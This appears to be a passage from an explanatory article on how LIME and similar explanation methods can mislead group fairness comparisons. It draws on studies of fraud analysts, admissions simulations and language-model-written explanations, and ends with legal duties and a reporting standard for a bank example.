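Chang and colleagues also suggest investigating whether police treat these men differently, which could distort both the count of prior offences and the record of reoffending. This investigation should come before either remedy, because if police arrest these men more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts recorded reoffending more accurately will also reproduce the distortion more closely.

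The bank couldn't copy the first remedy and choose each applicant's model by sex, because US credit rules bar lenders from considering sex or race when they judge creditworthiness.

### A simulation of unequal explanations

Fidelity gaps matter in practice only if they change somebody's decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated this for a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation. The simulation uses four probabilities that the officer decides correctly:

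| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 0.928 | 0.90 |
| Model is wrong | 0.650 | 0.68 |

The researchers kept average fidelity at 85 percent and varied the fidelity for each sex by up to 15 points from that average. Larger fidelity gaps between the sexes produced larger gaps in the officer's accuracy. The researchers estimate that this could result in more than 200 wrong decisions in a year with 60,000 applicants.

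The size of this effect can be calculated from the table. If the model is right for 95 percent of applicants, a faithful explanation raises the officer's accuracy by 0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 3.0, or about 2.5 percentage points. If explanations are faithful for 100 percent of one sex and 70 percent of the other, the officer's accuracy differs between the sexes by about 0.76 points. With 30,000 applicants of each sex, that makes about 227 more wrong decisions for one sex than for the other. Because average fidelity stays the same, the gap moves errors from one group to the other without changing the total.

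The result also depends on numbers that nobody measured. The two probabilities for faithful explanations come from an experiment in which people judged beer reviews with the help of LIME, but the researchers chose the two for unfaithful explanations because they seemed reasonable. The whole effect comes from the differences between the columns. Under these assumptions, faithful explanations would even make decisions worse if the model were right less than about 52 percent of the time, because the officer would accept more of its mistakes. Balagopalan and colleagues call for studies with real users to test the assumptions.

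### Experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments tested LIME with professionals doing their own jobs. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three fraud analysts to accept or decline online payments that a fraud model was uncertain about. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally a six-feature explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree-based models.

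The score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62 to 51 percent. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, although none differed significantly from the score alone. Half of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They kept the true fraud rate of 15 percent, showed 500 transactions in each condition and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added explanations that listed randomly chosen features. Their main measure, called lost revenue in the table, was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. All figures are percentages.

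| Information shown | Accuracy (Jesus and colleagues) | Accuracy (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | Lost revenue (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | Analyst "sure" of decision (Amarasinghe and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 24 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 36 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 27 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 33 |
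| With random features | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | – |

Accuracy is a poor measure of performance in the second experiment because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85 percent of the time. On lost revenue, no explanation method differed significantly from the score alone, and random features did about as well as the real methods. Taken together, the three real methods slowed the analysts down. However, LIME significantly increased the share of decisions that analysts felt sure about, from 24 to 36 percent.

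With only three analysts, neither experiment can show how fraud analysts in general respond. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the analysts learned to ignore explanations along the way. Still, the second experiment is the better guide to real work because its fraud rate, choices and costs match those of the job.

Jesus and colleagues also report that LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features across all its explanations, and that one feature appeared in 89.7 percent of them. SHAP used 89 features. LIME's narrow range is consistent with its default use of almost the same artificial cases for every explanation. When nearly every explanation includes the same feature, counts of top features can hardly differ between groups.

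### More confidence without more accuracy

A larger recent study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern with other explanations. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who saw either one of eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. No version improved accuracy significantly, with odds ratios between 0.76 and 1.19 compared with no explanation. Several raised confidence, and one multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. For example, an odds ratio of 1.4 would raise accuracy from 80 to 85 percent.

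The study also found no positive association between technical measures of an explanation's quality, such as faithfulness and sparsity, and how clear people found it or how confident they felt. A bank therefore can't use a good fidelity score as evidence that its staff will understand an explanation, or staff approval as evidence of fidelity.

The evidence from medicine is more limited because it consists largely of ratings. In a pilot described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed three patient cases and rated LIME's explanations 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for plots of SHAP values over the whole dataset. One comment was that LIME was too technical for routine use without extra support. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for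 up to 24 percent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Dermatologists with very high or very low trust relied on it too much or too little.

All of these people judged single cases with the case's data in front of them. Someone reading a chart of group averages has much less to check it against, so the risk of unjustified confidence may be greater.

### When a language model writes the explanation

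Applicants rarely see a list of weights, and organisations increasingly use language models to turn attributions into prose. This step can introduce disparities between groups even if the attributions have none. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested this on 100 people from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. A random forest that didn't use protected attributes such as sex or race had given each person an unfavourable prediction. Five language models wrote explanations from each person's profile and three most important SHAP values. The researchers varied whether the profile included the person's true protected attributes, left them out or replaced one with a different value.

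The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, described the direction of a feature's effect correctly 98.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for GPT-4o mini. In most errors, the language model plausibly but wrongly presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations gave the opposite direction in 37 of 39 cases. Because more than half of the women had this much experience, compared with a quarter of the men, the explanations were right about the direction of the most important feature for only 37 percent of women, against 70 percent of men. This gap is a composition difference, meaning that it comes from the different makeup of the two groups. The same pattern appeared between younger and older employees, and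 relabelling the younger ones as older hardly changed the error rate.

Other disparities came from the protected attribute itself. In 38 percent of its explanations for non-white law school applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated that race and gender had played no role. The rate for non-white applicants fell to 10 percent when the researchers relabelled them as white. These statements used up part of the 250-word limit. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the features outside the top three when the profile included race, and 28.0 percent when it did not.

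Every setup showed a significant disparity between groups except the one that used the two most faithful language models and left the protected attributes out of the profiles. With 100 people per dataset, smaller disparities could have gone undetected. Faithfulness here means only agreement with the SHAP values. A language model that reported LIME's weights perfectly would still repeat LIME's errors.

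### Legal duties to give reasons

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI. Under Article 86, as Van den Bulck and colleagues summarise it, a person affected by a decision based on such a system has a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. They point out that the article doesn't address differences between the explanations that social groups receive.

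In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to tell a refused applicant either the specific principal reasons for the refusal or how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

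Neither law requires a particular explanation method, so a lender could use LIME to draft its reasons, but the weights alone would be a poor basis for the final version. In the earlier example of a minority borrower whose high debt raises the predicted risk, default LIME gives that debt a negative weight, so a notice based on the largest positive weights would leave out a true reason for the refusal. The reasons could also change between runs when two weights are close. Under the EU rule, even a correct list of weights would be incomplete, since it doesn't show what role the model's score played in the procedure or whether an employee reviewed it.

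A lender can test the reasons for a refusal directly by setting each of the applicant's ten features in turn to a value typical of accepted applicants and recording how much its model's predicted risk falls. It should also test pairs of features, because if either low income or high debt is enough for a refusal, an applicant with both would still be refused after correcting only one. Testing every pair takes another 45 queries, so the whole check takes 56, including the original row, far fewer than one LIME explanation needs. The lender still has to choose the typical values and avoid unrealistic combinations, and it should tell the applicant what the comparison is.

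### Interpretable models and outside audits

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using black-box models for such decisions. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) summarises the influential position of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, because an explanation of a black-box model is always approximate and may not match how the model works. Balagopalan and colleagues add that errors in these explanations can affect some groups more than others.

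For the bank, an interpretable model could be a scorecard with one term per feature and a few explicit interactions. If debt counted differently for renters and owners, the scorecard would contain a term for that difference, and anyone could read its size. This would avoid the errors that come from approximating a model with a surrogate, and the results wouldn't change with the random seed. Differences in the composition of the two groups would remain, however.

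Simple models generally predict less well, according to Jesus and colleagues, and this is the usual objection to them. But it isn't always true of tables like the bank's. When Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) trained three models on the COMPAS data for *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, logistic regression was 74.5 percent accurate, a neural network 73.8 and a random forest 71.9. They didn't tune the logistic regression or the forest, so better settings might have reversed the order. It would be sensible for the bank to build the scorecard and measure any loss in accuracy.

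People who examine someone else's model have good reason to use methods that explain a finished model, because they often can't change it. Jesus and colleagues studied a fraud model already in use and had no permission to modify it, so they could test only methods of this kind. Regulators and outside auditors are often in the same position. However, a model's owner can make such explanations misleading.

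There can be good reasons to examine a model from outside, but they don't justify relying on LIME averages. Running LIME requires submitting artificial rows to the model, so anyone who can run it can also change one feature in real applicants' records and compare the outputs. An auditor who receives only finished explanations can't make this comparison and should ask for query access before drawing conclusions about groups.

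### What to report

LIME's software doesn't prompt analysts for the information a group comparison needs. Alikhademi and colleagues checked it against a list of features useful for detecting unfairness and found that it had none for sensitive attributes or for comparing accuracy across groups. Reports should also state how much results vary between seeds. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested whether changing how the data represented age would alter the weight given to age. For LIME, the change in weight was larger than the variation between runs in only two of six conditions.

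The table gives a short reporting standard, filled in for the bank. In this example, the bank's model is linear, the analyst has explained its predictions for 200 women and 200 men, and the average income weight is +0.020 for women and −0.020 for men.

| Item | What to state | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Class explained, bins, kernel width, perturbed rows, features kept | "Default"; quartiles of the whole table; 2.37; 5,000; all ten |
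| Seeds | Whether the seed changes between people, and how much a weight varies between runs | New seed for each person; standard deviation of 0.005 |
| Aggregation formula | The formula, and how it treats missing weights | Signed mean; no weights missing |
| Group feature distributions | Share of each group in each bin, from lowest to highest | Women 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent; men 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent |
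| Fidelity per group | Average error of the weights against direct queries, with its sign | About zero for women and for men |
| Interval | The gap, its 95 percent interval and the number of comparisons made | 0.041 (0.032 to 0.049); one comparison |
| Direct check | Change in predicted risk when only this feature changes, by group | Raising income from 24,000 to 64,000 lowers risk by 0.08 for women and for men |

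The direct check shows that the model applies the same rule to women and men, and the bin shares show that the gap arises because the women have lower incomes. An analyst who published only the gap and its interval would lead readers to believe that the model uses income differently for the two groups.
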